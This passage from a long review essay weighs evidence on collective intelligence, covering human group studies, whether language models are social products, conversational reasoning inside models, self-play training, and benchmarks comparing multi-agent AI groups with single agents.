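The comparison is imperfect. Woolley, in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, describes three parts of good collaboration: effort, a sensible strategy, and giving each job to the members who are best at it. A group can only use skills its members have. Rowe and colleagues also point out that the 22 studies all came from the same research team, only about half had been published, and most of the independent studies left out had reached different conclusions.

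Tests by other researchers give smaller effects. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the group factor and performance on other tasks, or about 7% of the variation. The correlation for members' IQ was only 0.06, but that figure comes from just five samples. In the 2024 study, results from 85 students in 29 groups fitted two factors better than one, and individual and collective measures both predicted grades for group assignments. Two members of the original camp have also moved away from the simplest version of the theory. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, found separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning beneath the general one.

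Organisation seems to affect what a small group can do. It is unclear whether it matters more than the members' ability, and experiments with small groups provide very little evidence about organisations of thousands of people.

Woolley also offers a way to tell whether an ability belongs to a group or to its individual members. When several authors each write a chapter of a book, a reader can trace every part to one person. On an assembly line, each worker passes something to the next. In what she calls reciprocal work, members keep responding to one another, and nobody can trace the result to any one of them. The ability clearly belongs to the group only in this last kind of work. Brainstorming, a standard example of group creativity, mostly doesn't qualify, because groups produce the most ideas when their members work largely apart.

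### Larger populations and better tools

Anthropologists have looked for collective intelligence on a larger scale, in the tools that whole societies make. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) lists three reasons why larger populations might have more tools. Larger populations have more inventors. They also have more learners, so a skill is less likely to die with the last person who knows it. And contact between groups lets people combine ideas from different places.

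Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They used ethnographic records to compare the fishing and foraging tools of ten island populations around the time of early European contact. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which then had about 275,000 people, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. They also counted each tool's working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one, and a baited bamboo crab trap has 16. Islands with smaller populations had simpler tools.

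Ten islands are a small sample, but contact between groups is easier to track on islands than on continents. Two earlier studies found no effect of population size, but they looked at peoples on continents, where nobody had recorded how much contact groups had with their neighbours. That contact could have hidden an effect, because population size matters less when small groups can learn from their neighbours.

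Population size is linked to the number and complexity of tools in some societies but not others. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* covers 40 groups that farmed or herded. Population size explained 27% of the variation in how many tools they had and 39% of the variation in the tools' complexity. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study of North American hunter-gatherers by the anthropologist Mark Collard and his colleagues, in which the risk of running out of food predicted tool use better than population size did. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects population size as a general explanation of the archaeological record. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) also disputes the link, using data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania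 itself.

Laboratory experiments can vary the size of a group directly, which field studies can't. Maxime Derex and colleagues did so in 2013 with a simple technology and a more complex one. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, their experiment is evidence that larger groups are better at keeping a technology, but not that they make technology more complex. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports the opposite of what the theory predicts. In its experiment, people made paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants. Over successive generations, the planes flew further only when people had one predecessor to learn from, and they improved about as much as those of people who practised alone. People with more planes to study had better examples, but they may have had too much to hold in mind.

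The best-supported benefit of a large population is that it loses less knowledge. This matters a great deal for people who rely on memory and imitation, but much less for AI agents, because a computer can store and copy a file exactly. The argument for groups of agents therefore has to depend on inventing and combining ideas, and the evidence from humans that larger groups do this better is weaker.

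### Brains as well as culture

Chimpanzees also live in groups and pass on habits such as tool use, but they have not developed writing or law. Chimpanzees that researchers raised among people learned some signs but nothing like full human language. Human brains are also about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, so the difference between the two species can't all be social.

This objection applies to Evans and colleagues' first step. They say that no earlier leap was an upgrade to "individual cognitive hardware", but Dunbar's hypothesis proposes such an upgrade, in which life in larger groups favoured animals with larger brains. If he is right, groups led to better brains, and the extra ability was in individuals.

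The objection has little force in more recent history. People's brains have changed little since the first scribes kept grain accounts, yet their societies now build spacecraft. Kline and Boyd similarly conclude that prehistoric populations with comparable cognitive abilities may have left very different archaeological records. Organisation can multiply what individuals do once they are capable enough to use language and learn from one another, but it has not done this for chimpanzees.

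For AI, this suggests that the two views may describe different stages. Larger and better-trained models could first make each member of a group capable enough, and then how the members work together would matter more. It also means the success of human societies can't show that a large group of weak models would become intelligent.

### Is a company a superintelligence?

Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* compared AI with companies in 2013. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky examines the comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* and argues that how well it holds depends on whether a task can be split up.

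Boeing's engineers can design a far better airliner together than any one of them could alone, because thousands of people can work on different parts. A game of Go can't be divided up this way. If a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go match in 2010, it probably wouldn't have played much better than its best player, and so would have lost to the world champion. Kasparov won a chess game against a large online team called "the World". Yudkowsky thinks company strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, since companies often make strategic choices that their smartest employees can see are poor.

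If a group must outperform its best member to have collective intelligence, companies have it for some tasks but not others. That advantage is too narrow for superintelligence. Companies are also no faster than their staff. They can do little to improve their employees' minds, and attempts to improve how a company thinks often add bureaucracy.

One reply to part of this is that *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. By that definition, Microsoft in 2010 could have used a Go program, and a company today can include thousands of AI agents. The limits on speed and self-improvement then weaken as machines take over more of the work. But the machines would cause this change, so someone who expects superintelligence to come from data and computing power could accept the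 reply without changing their view.

Yudkowsky's objection works well against Weyl because it shows how little today's institutions resemble a system that surpasses people at nearly everything, but it works less well against groups of AI agents. Arbital lists several advantages an AI would have over a company: it could run faster, rewrite its own algorithms, and work as one large mind instead of many small ones exchanging words. It could also run more and more copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and those copies would be a group. Evans and colleagues would question whether perfect cooperation is desirable, since they see conflict between different perspectives as a resource, but neither side thinks AI groups must have the weaknesses of a corporation.

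In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander responds to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that fears of a ruthless superintelligence really describe runaway capitalism. Alexander accepts that companies and AI systems could both pursue a narrow goal at the expense of everything else people value, but he denies that this similarity shows whether the fears are mistaken. Stars resemble fusion power plants, yet nobody concludes that engineers will never build a fusion power plant. If anything, the resemblance shows that fusion works.

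This objection still holds because, even if markets and democracies deserve to be called superintelligent, that is no reason to expect a single machine to fall short of superintelligence. To rule out a superintelligent machine, Evans and colleagues would need evidence about machines, as well as evidence that societies have been remarkably successful.

### The best single thought

Adding people to a group increases the amount of thinking, but it may not improve the best thought that anyone in the group has. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of ten thousand average physicists, who would probably fail to invent general relativity as Einstein did because his thinking was of a higher quality. In Bostrom's terms, a collective superintelligence would not automatically be a quality superintelligence.

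One answer is that a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally able. If ability follows a normal distribution with the same spread as IQ scores, the best of 100 people would score about 138 on average, the best of 10,000 about 158, and the best of a million about 173. Each hundredfold increase in group size adds less than the one before. The calculation also depends on people being different from one another, so a million copies of one AI model may gain much less from being a larger group.

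Even Einstein's thought was partly a group's work. General relativity needed a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had begun in the 1850s, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann helped him find and use it. Riemann and Einstein never met, and this division of the work over time would have been hard to plan in advance. Yet someone still had to take the last step, and ten thousand physicists with the same mathematics might not have taken it.

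The objection therefore still holds for problems whose crucial step can't be divided. Nobody knows how many important problems are like this. Aircraft design suggests that much valuable work can be divided, and a group could transform medicine or engineering without having an idea as deep as Einstein's.

### Collective stupidity

Groups can also make people less intelligent. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to the manifesto, the network scientist Petter Holme suggests that the mechanisms that make groups clever and those that make them stupid may now balance out. In that case, an earlier surplus of collective intelligence over collective stupidity brought humanity to its present knowledge, AI systems learned that knowledge, and neither people nor AI agents will get much further.

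He cites the diminishing returns on scientific research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale. This is suggestive at best, because returns would also diminish if scientists made the easier discoveries first, and additional research still produces some results. The paper-plane experiment is better evidence that a larger group can do worse, since it compared groups of different sizes at the same task.

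Evans and colleagues could reply that foolish groups are badly organised. They don't claim that every crowd is wise, and they want developers to design hierarchy, specialisation and structured disagreement into groups of agents. But this reply makes their claim hard to refute, because a supporter can credit every success to the group and blame every failure on its design. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which designs should work, and then compare them with a single agent that has the same computing power.

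Holme's more basic objection is to analogies with human society, including his own. Agents resemble people today because they learned from people, but commercial pressure could soon make them very different, and the wisdom or stupidity of human crowds would then be a poor guide to theirs. He also warns against trusting promises of a breakthrough from people with a stake in the result. The manifesto comes from three members of a research team at Google.

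## How much does a single model owe to human society?

Even a language model running alone on one computer has learned from the writing of millions of people. Evans and colleagues therefore count a single model as a social product and call every parameter "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". If they are right, adding data and compute also draws on society, so the scaling view and the social view partly overlap.

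### Models as libraries and markets

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the longer version of this argument. James Evans wrote it with a political scientist, a psychologist and a statistician. They compare large models with two kinds of older invention, and think it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents. Cultural technologies such as writing, print and internet search give people access to what others have found out. Social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies condense what many people know into a summary that others can act on. A price leaves out nearly all the detail, for example, but when the price of flour rises, a baker can use less of it without knowing anything about the harvest.

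Farrell and colleagues think a large model's ability comes mainly from people, and less from the algorithms that extract patterns from their writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

Farrell and colleagues therefore expect that more data and compute will not turn large models into agents that test their beliefs against the world and set themselves new goals. They accept that some artificial system might have these abilities one day, since human brains do. They also expect models to be most accurate in situations common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

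The prediction about new situations has held up badly in mathematics. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The training data can't have contained the solution, though it may have contained most of the ideas needed for it. Farrell and colleagues based their prediction on how models learn to reproduce the probabilities of human text. Reinforcement learning instead rewards correct answers, however improbable the text that leads to them. So the argument is stronger against larger pretraining runs than against current training methods as a whole. Two of the four, Farrell and Shalizi, still maintain in their 2026 restatement, *AI as Social Technology*, that it is a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the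 making.

Even if models are summaries of human knowledge, that may not limit them much. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a model could reveal patterns across all human knowledge that no individual can see. A summary that does this would do more than store knowledge, and nobody knows how many discoveries could come from combining what people have already written.

### A discussion inside one model

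The manifesto's second claim about single models is that they reason by holding a kind of conversation. The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. It compares six models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Two, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are reasoning models, and the other four are ordinary chat models. Two of the chat models each share a base model (the model as it stands after pretraining) with one of the reasoning models, which makes the comparison fairly close.

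Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each chain of thought and counted four behaviours: posing and answering a question, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's. Kim and colleagues then compared the models on the same problems, adjusting for text length. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose and answer questions, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile perspectives. Setting perspectives against each other, the behaviour most like a debate, is not among the significant increases listed for DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B showed larger gaps, of 29 to 46 points, across all four behaviours.

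The ordinary models rarely did any of this, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 671 billion. Size alone had not produced the behaviour.

To find out whether the behaviour helps, Kim and colleagues intervened inside a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and chose a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" when a speaker is surprised or has just realised something. As the model wrote each token, they added some of this feature to the activity of one middle layer:

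$$h' = h + s\,d$$

Here *h* is the layer's normal activity, *d* is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and *s* is the strength of the intervention. They tested the model on 1,024 puzzles from the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, one way to reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. At a strength of 10, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. At −10, accuracy fell to 23.8%. Strengths of 15 and −15 made the model less accurate.

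The gain is large, but it may have little to do with conversation. The same intervention also made the model compare its result with the target nearly six more times per puzzle, and people working alone also express surprise when they notice a mistake. When Kim and colleagues amplified randomly chosen conversational features, the model scored only about four points higher than with randomly chosen non-conversational ones, so most of the improvement was specific to the feature for surprise. Their statistical analysis attributes only a minority of the effect to checking and planning, and conversation is just one possible explanation for the rest.

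### Who gets the credit?

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues took a small base model with 3 billion parameters and trained it on Countdown by reinforcement learning. The reward was

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format}$$

where each term is 1 or 0. Nothing in the reward favoured conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model increasingly posed questions to itself and set perspectives against each other. Shifts of perspective became more common until about step 160 and then declined. Reconciliation hardly increased at all.

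A supporter of scaling can point out that nobody designed this discussion. A general method found it by trial and error because it raised the score, as Sutton's essay would lead one to expect. A supporter of the social view can reply that the method settled on something that looks like people arguing, and that the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning evolved for argument. Both views fit the data. The base model had already been trained on an enormous number of human arguments, so the experiment may have strengthened an existing habit. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent review, raises the same doubt, noting that dialogue might be the best way to reason or just a common pattern in the training data that works well enough. Someone could test this by repeating the experiment with a base model that had never been trained on conversations.

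According to the review, the last experiment is the most convincing. Before reinforcement learning, some models were trained on 500 Countdown solutions written as dialogues between two to four characters, and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue group scored 38% and the monologue group 28%, while a model without this earlier training scored 6%. The two groups ended up almost level in one family of models, but in another the dialogue group was at 40% by step 150, when the monologue group had stalled at around 18%.

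The two sets of examples may differ in more than the number of speakers. In the sample dialogue, one character makes a mistake and another starts again, while the sample monologue goes straight to the answer and then checks it. Models trained on dialogues could therefore have learned to recover from mistakes, which a single speaker can also do. The dialogue-trained models also later learned to spot false political headlines faster than the unprepared model, but that comparison provides no evidence about whether dialogue works better than monologue.

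### One set of parameters

Human groups benefit greatly because each member knows something the others don't. The baker's price is useful because it reflects information from farmers he has never met. The "voices" in a chain of thought share the same parameters and can all draw on the same text, so none of them has private information. They can try different approaches to a problem, which has some value, but none can supply information the model didn't already contain. Any ability they add is still located in one model.

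It is also unclear how closely a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produces its answer. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop treating this text as a record of thinking. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that support this view. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In a 2025 study of open models, 30% to 60% of reasoning steps had almost no effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

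Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that an earlier critique by Apple researchers depended on a quirk of training that newer models don't have. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. Kim and colleagues partly avoid the problem, since their main intervention changed the network's internal activity and didn't rely on reading the text. But the intervention could have increased both conversation and accuracy through some third process. The review lists three possibilities that fit the results equally well, and Kim and colleagues don't choose among them: the model may have learned useful patterns of speech, it may represent distinct reasoners internally, or it may combine hypotheses in a way that only looks like a conversation.

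The manifesto goes further and says that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. According to the review, social behaviours account for only about 20% of that advantage in the study's statistical model, and this kind of model can't establish causes.

If reasoning models worked by simulating several minds, they might be expected to do well at theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) found that they generally did no better at this than ordinary models, and that making some of them reason for longer lowered their scores. Removing the multiple-choice options raised scores a lot on one test, so the way the models handle answer options may be part of the problem. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring social skill from the models' reasoning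 text.

### Learning without human examples

One way to test the claim that ability comes from human communication is to see what a system can learn without any. In 2017, AlphaZero became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. It had the rules of each game but no human games to study, so its parameters reflected only its own play. People had invented the games and written the learning program, but they had not taught it how to play well.

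Language models came closer to this with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, the model is rewarded when its final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts that the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from these rewards without human-written chains of reasoning. It began to check its own work and reconsider, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. The developers added supervised training in the full version, partly to make its reasoning readable to people.

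It is disputed whether this training creates ability or only brings out what pretraining put there. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 1% chance on its first try but a 92% chance over 256 tries. Reinforcement learning might raise the first-try chance to 60%, a large practical gain, although the base model could already solve the problem. If the base model never succeeds, no attempt earns a reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that the methods of the time left models within the limits of their base models. That would mean a model owes a very large debt to the human writing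 its base model was trained on.

Later work weakens this conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first finds problems at the edge of a base model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Scores rose in three families of models, both when the models had one attempt at each problem and when they had 256. The limit was therefore not fixed, but it moved with outside help that AlphaZero did not need.

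People also choose the questions in most of this training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed that contribution by having one model both set and solve its own programming tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The model might have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program. A Python interpreter runs the code and determines the correct result. To keep the tasks at a useful level, the model earns a reward for each task it sets:

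$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar r$ is the share of its own attempts that succeed. A task it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, one it solves half the time earns 0.5, and one it always or never solves earns nothing.

The resulting model scored an average of 1.8 points higher across mathematics and programming than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Although all the training tasks were in programming, average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for one version with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 for another that had started with more training on code. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. These results support the scaling view, but the "zero data" in the paper's subtitle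 refers only to this last stage of training. Every version began as a pretrained model that had already learned from human text and code, and people had designed the programming language and the three types of task.

### Debt and dependence

Human contributions to a model are a historical debt if people had to make them before the model could acquire its ability. They are a continuing dependence if the model would get worse or stop improving without more of them. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that all new human contributions stopped tomorrow. AlphaZero would play as well as before and could continue training. A language model could still prove theorems, and it could still write cover letters without new examples from people.

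Farrell and colleagues have a very strong case that a model owes its abilities to human society. But where an ability came from is little evidence of where it is now or how far it can grow. Most adults learned to read from someone else but can now read alone. The manifesto's phrase "every parameter" is also too strong for current models, because a growing share of training adjusts the parameters according to whether a program ran or an answer was right.

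The evidence that models depend on people varies with what people supply. Models partly depend on new human writing, because their knowledge of laws, prices and events goes out of date. Farrell and colleagues point out that the companies that distribute information profit from getting it cheaply, while the people who produce it need to earn a living. If models take away newspapers' income, there may be less new reporting for later models to learn from. In programming, *Absolute Zero* suggests that models can take over from people in setting tasks, at least for a while.

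Standards of success are harder to replace. In mathematics and programming, people have already put much of their standard into software such as Lean, which checks formal proofs by the same rules even when no human could have found them. Elsewhere, developers employ people to rate answers, and Farrell and colleagues count tens of thousands of these raters. A model can learn to imitate them, but the imitation is reliable only for answers similar to those the raters have seen.

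Some of these ratings stand in for facts that a laboratory or a market could eventually supply. Whether a drug works doesn't depend on what a rater thinks, so a system that could run its own trials would depend less on human opinion. Other standards are set by what people accept. Whether a contract term is reasonable or a joke is funny depends on people who keep changing their minds, so a model can't settle the matter by practising against itself.

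## Do groups of AI agents achieve more than one agent?

Separate agents can gather different information, unlike the voices in a single model's reasoning. Even copies of one model can each search different documents, run different programs and keep their own notes. The claim about agent groups concerns superintelligence, but the evidence so far only addresses whether a group can outperform one agent.

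### How developers arrange agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups of four designs. (They are not the team that studied conversation inside reasoning models.)

- In an independent group, each agent works alone, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, a coordinator divides up the task, gives the parts to helpers, checks their work and combines it.
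- In a decentralised group, every agent exchanges messages with every other, over several rounds of debate, until they agree.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator, but the helpers can also send one another some messages.

These designs need very different numbers of connections. A coordinator with *n* helpers needs *n* connections. If all *n* agents communicate directly with one another, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 6 for four agents and about 50 million for 10,000. A coordinator avoids most of those connections but can become a bottleneck because every message passes through it.

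Someone has to choose each of these arrangements in advance. Genewein and colleagues also allow for groups that organise themselves, much as a market does. One example is the Contract Net protocol from 1980, in which an agent announces a job, others bid for it, and the first agent picks a winner. No agent needs to know the whole plan, but the bids have to indicate accurately who can do the work. An open network is looser still, with agents that have different owners meeting on a shared platform and replying to whatever they like.

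### A fair comparison

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, put into symbols the requirement that a group beat its best member:

$$g(f_1,\dots,f_n,\mathcal{I})>\max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how well agent *i* does on task *x* alone, $\mathcal{I}$ is the way the agents interact, and *g* is how well the group does.

The formula doesn't account for compute. Ten agents can easily use ten times as much compute as one, and a single model also does better when it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. If the ten agents do better, the extra compute could be the whole reason. A fair test of organisation therefore gives the single agent as much compute as the whole group.

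Sometimes a single agent can't use all the compute available to it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and may confuse similar passages in a very long text. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives this as a reason for using groups, since each member has less text to handle and the group as a whole can use more tokens. In such cases, organisation lets the system use the compute, so the two are not rival explanations.

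### Why the agents' mistakes must differ

A group can gain something even if its members never talk. Suppose eleven agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least six are right is

$$P=\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,11-j}\approx 0.75$$

If each agent is right 60% of the time and the agents make mistakes independently, a majority vote of 101 agents is right about 98% of the time. But if all the agents make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many agents vote. Voting can also lower accuracy on the hardest questions, which each agent usually gets wrong. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven independent agents is right about 25% of the time.

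Real agents are likely to fall somewhere between full independence and identical errors. If the errors of *n* agents have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging their estimates is as reliable as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, eleven agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent agents, and a million agents are equivalent to 2. At a correlation of 0.1, eleven agents are equivalent to 5.5 and a million to 10. Making the agents less alike can therefore help far more than adding a million copies.

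Groups of agents have an advantage when a program can recognise a correct answer, because only one agent has to find it. If eleven independent agents are each right 60% of the time, all of them will fail on only about one in 24,000 questions. This helps in mathematics and programming, where thousands of failed attempts do no harm if a checker can reject them.

Kim and colleagues measured how much their agents' work overlapped. The overlap was 0.41 in centralised groups and 0.50 in decentralised ones, meaning that more than one agent worked on roughly 40% to 50% of the subtasks. The measure is rough because the paper also defines it as the average similarity of the agents' outputs. It also differs from the correlation in the formula, since two agents that do the same subtask may make the same mistake or different ones. The duplication is useful when their mistakes differ.

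Agents can also lose their independence by talking. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian computing publication Mreža, describes an experiment by researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard. Each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group had to work out whose flag it was. A game ended when at least 85% of the agents agreed for three rounds in a row, or when they ran out of steps. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence to reach a decision, while larger ones split into opposing camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. The best size may be specific to this game, but the larger groups did worse even though they had more evidence in total.

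### Which tasks gain and which lose

The best evidence on organisation comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested 260 combinations of model, design and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and groups the same tools, instructions and total step limit, so each group had to divide its steps among its members. The table shows one of the better and one of the worse designs for each kind of task. The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a gain of 80.8% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

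| Task | One agent's score | A better design | A worse design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
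| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents. This average hides both large gains and large losses.

The transcripts help to explain the difference. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and never got far with any of them. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the group used much of its budget on messages.

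In financial analysis, most of the gain came from dividing the budget among several fresh attempts, not from communication. Agents that worked separately and had their answers joined together did 57% better than one agent, and the coordinator raised this to 80.8%. Discussion or supervision mattered more in web research, where independent agents did much worse than a single agent and agents that debated did slightly better.

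Groups also tended to help less when one agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent scored above about 45%, the drawbacks of coordination usually outweighed the benefits. Their own results include exceptions to this rule. Debate helped with office tasks even though one agent scored 62.9%, and a coordinator made performance worse on command-line tasks even though one agent scored only 34.4%. If the rule holds for newer models, a task that needs a group this year may need only one agent next year. Supporters of the agent-group claim could answer that developers will then give groups harder tasks.

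The paper reports that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The proportion of tasks that ended in failure rose only 1.1 to 1.3 times compared with single agents.

A formula based on the experiments picked the best design in 87% of the cases that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining about 37% of the variation. Groups and single agents had the same limit on steps, but groups needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance. This extra compute strengthens the evidence against groups from their losses in planning and slightly weakens the evidence for them from their gains in finance.

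The groups had at most four agents, so these results don't show what thousands would do. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) covers somewhat larger groups, which built applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book, which warned that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, as the added coordination began to take more tokens than the added agents saved. Groups of about eight were therefore the most efficient, but this result doesn't show which size of group built the best applications.

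### When the group has a larger budget

Groups of agents can look much better than a single agent when they use more tokens. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent gives subtasks to helpers that search in parallel. Epoch AI reports that the system beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. It used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

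Anthropic also reported that, on a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. This mostly supports the case for compute, and a buyer who saw only the 90.2% figure could easily credit teamwork with a gain that came largely from using more tokens. Organisation still matters, because a badly arranged group can waste tokens on pointless messages, as happened in Minecraft.

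The group also ran searches in parallel, which cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. This speed is a benefit even if one agent with the same budget could have found the same answers.

### Two million agents with nothing to do together

MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment, can be used to test whether numbers alone are enough for a group to outperform a single agent. No one assigns the agents roles or makes them answer one another. Li and colleagues added agents that looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers, then observed how the others responded.

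The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On MoltBook, at least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. The MoltBook rates were low mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments.

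For the 35 questions that did get comments, the figures were 11.4% and 8.6%, compared with 14.3% and 20.0% for the two models alone. So the agents did no better by talking, although 35 questions is a very small sample and the gap between 11.4% and 8.6% is a single question. Li and colleagues also removed direct answers from the discussions and gave the rest to nine models as background reading. Three improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. These changes may be mostly chance, since GPT-5.2 working alone scored 14.3% in one run and 8.6% in another on the same questions.

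The agents often ignored much easier tasks too. In one, several comments each contained part of the information needed for a primary-school arithmetic problem. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from ordinary members, but when agents tried to solve the problem, 11 of their 12 attempts were correct. In another, they only had to read the last number in a thread and write the next one. Thirty-five of the 50 threads got no reply, and only six of the 17 replies continued the count correctly.

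Most of MoltBook's members had the ability but didn't use it together. This is strong evidence against the idea that a large enough population will become intelligent without any organisation. Evans and colleagues don't hold that view, since they ask developers in their manifesto to design roles and institutions for agents. MoltBook is also weak evidence against a group whose members share a goal and have a reason to answer.

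### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is the best-known example of work by a very large group of agents with a shared goal. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down after a finite time, with quantities such as its speed growing without limit. This question is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million award.

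In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution. According to the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, around 10,000 agents using an internal OpenAI model worked at the same time during an 88-hour run. The proof concludes that the flow of a fluid under a smooth outside force can break down. The official problem statement accepts this kind of answer, though mathematicians would still want to know what happens without the force.

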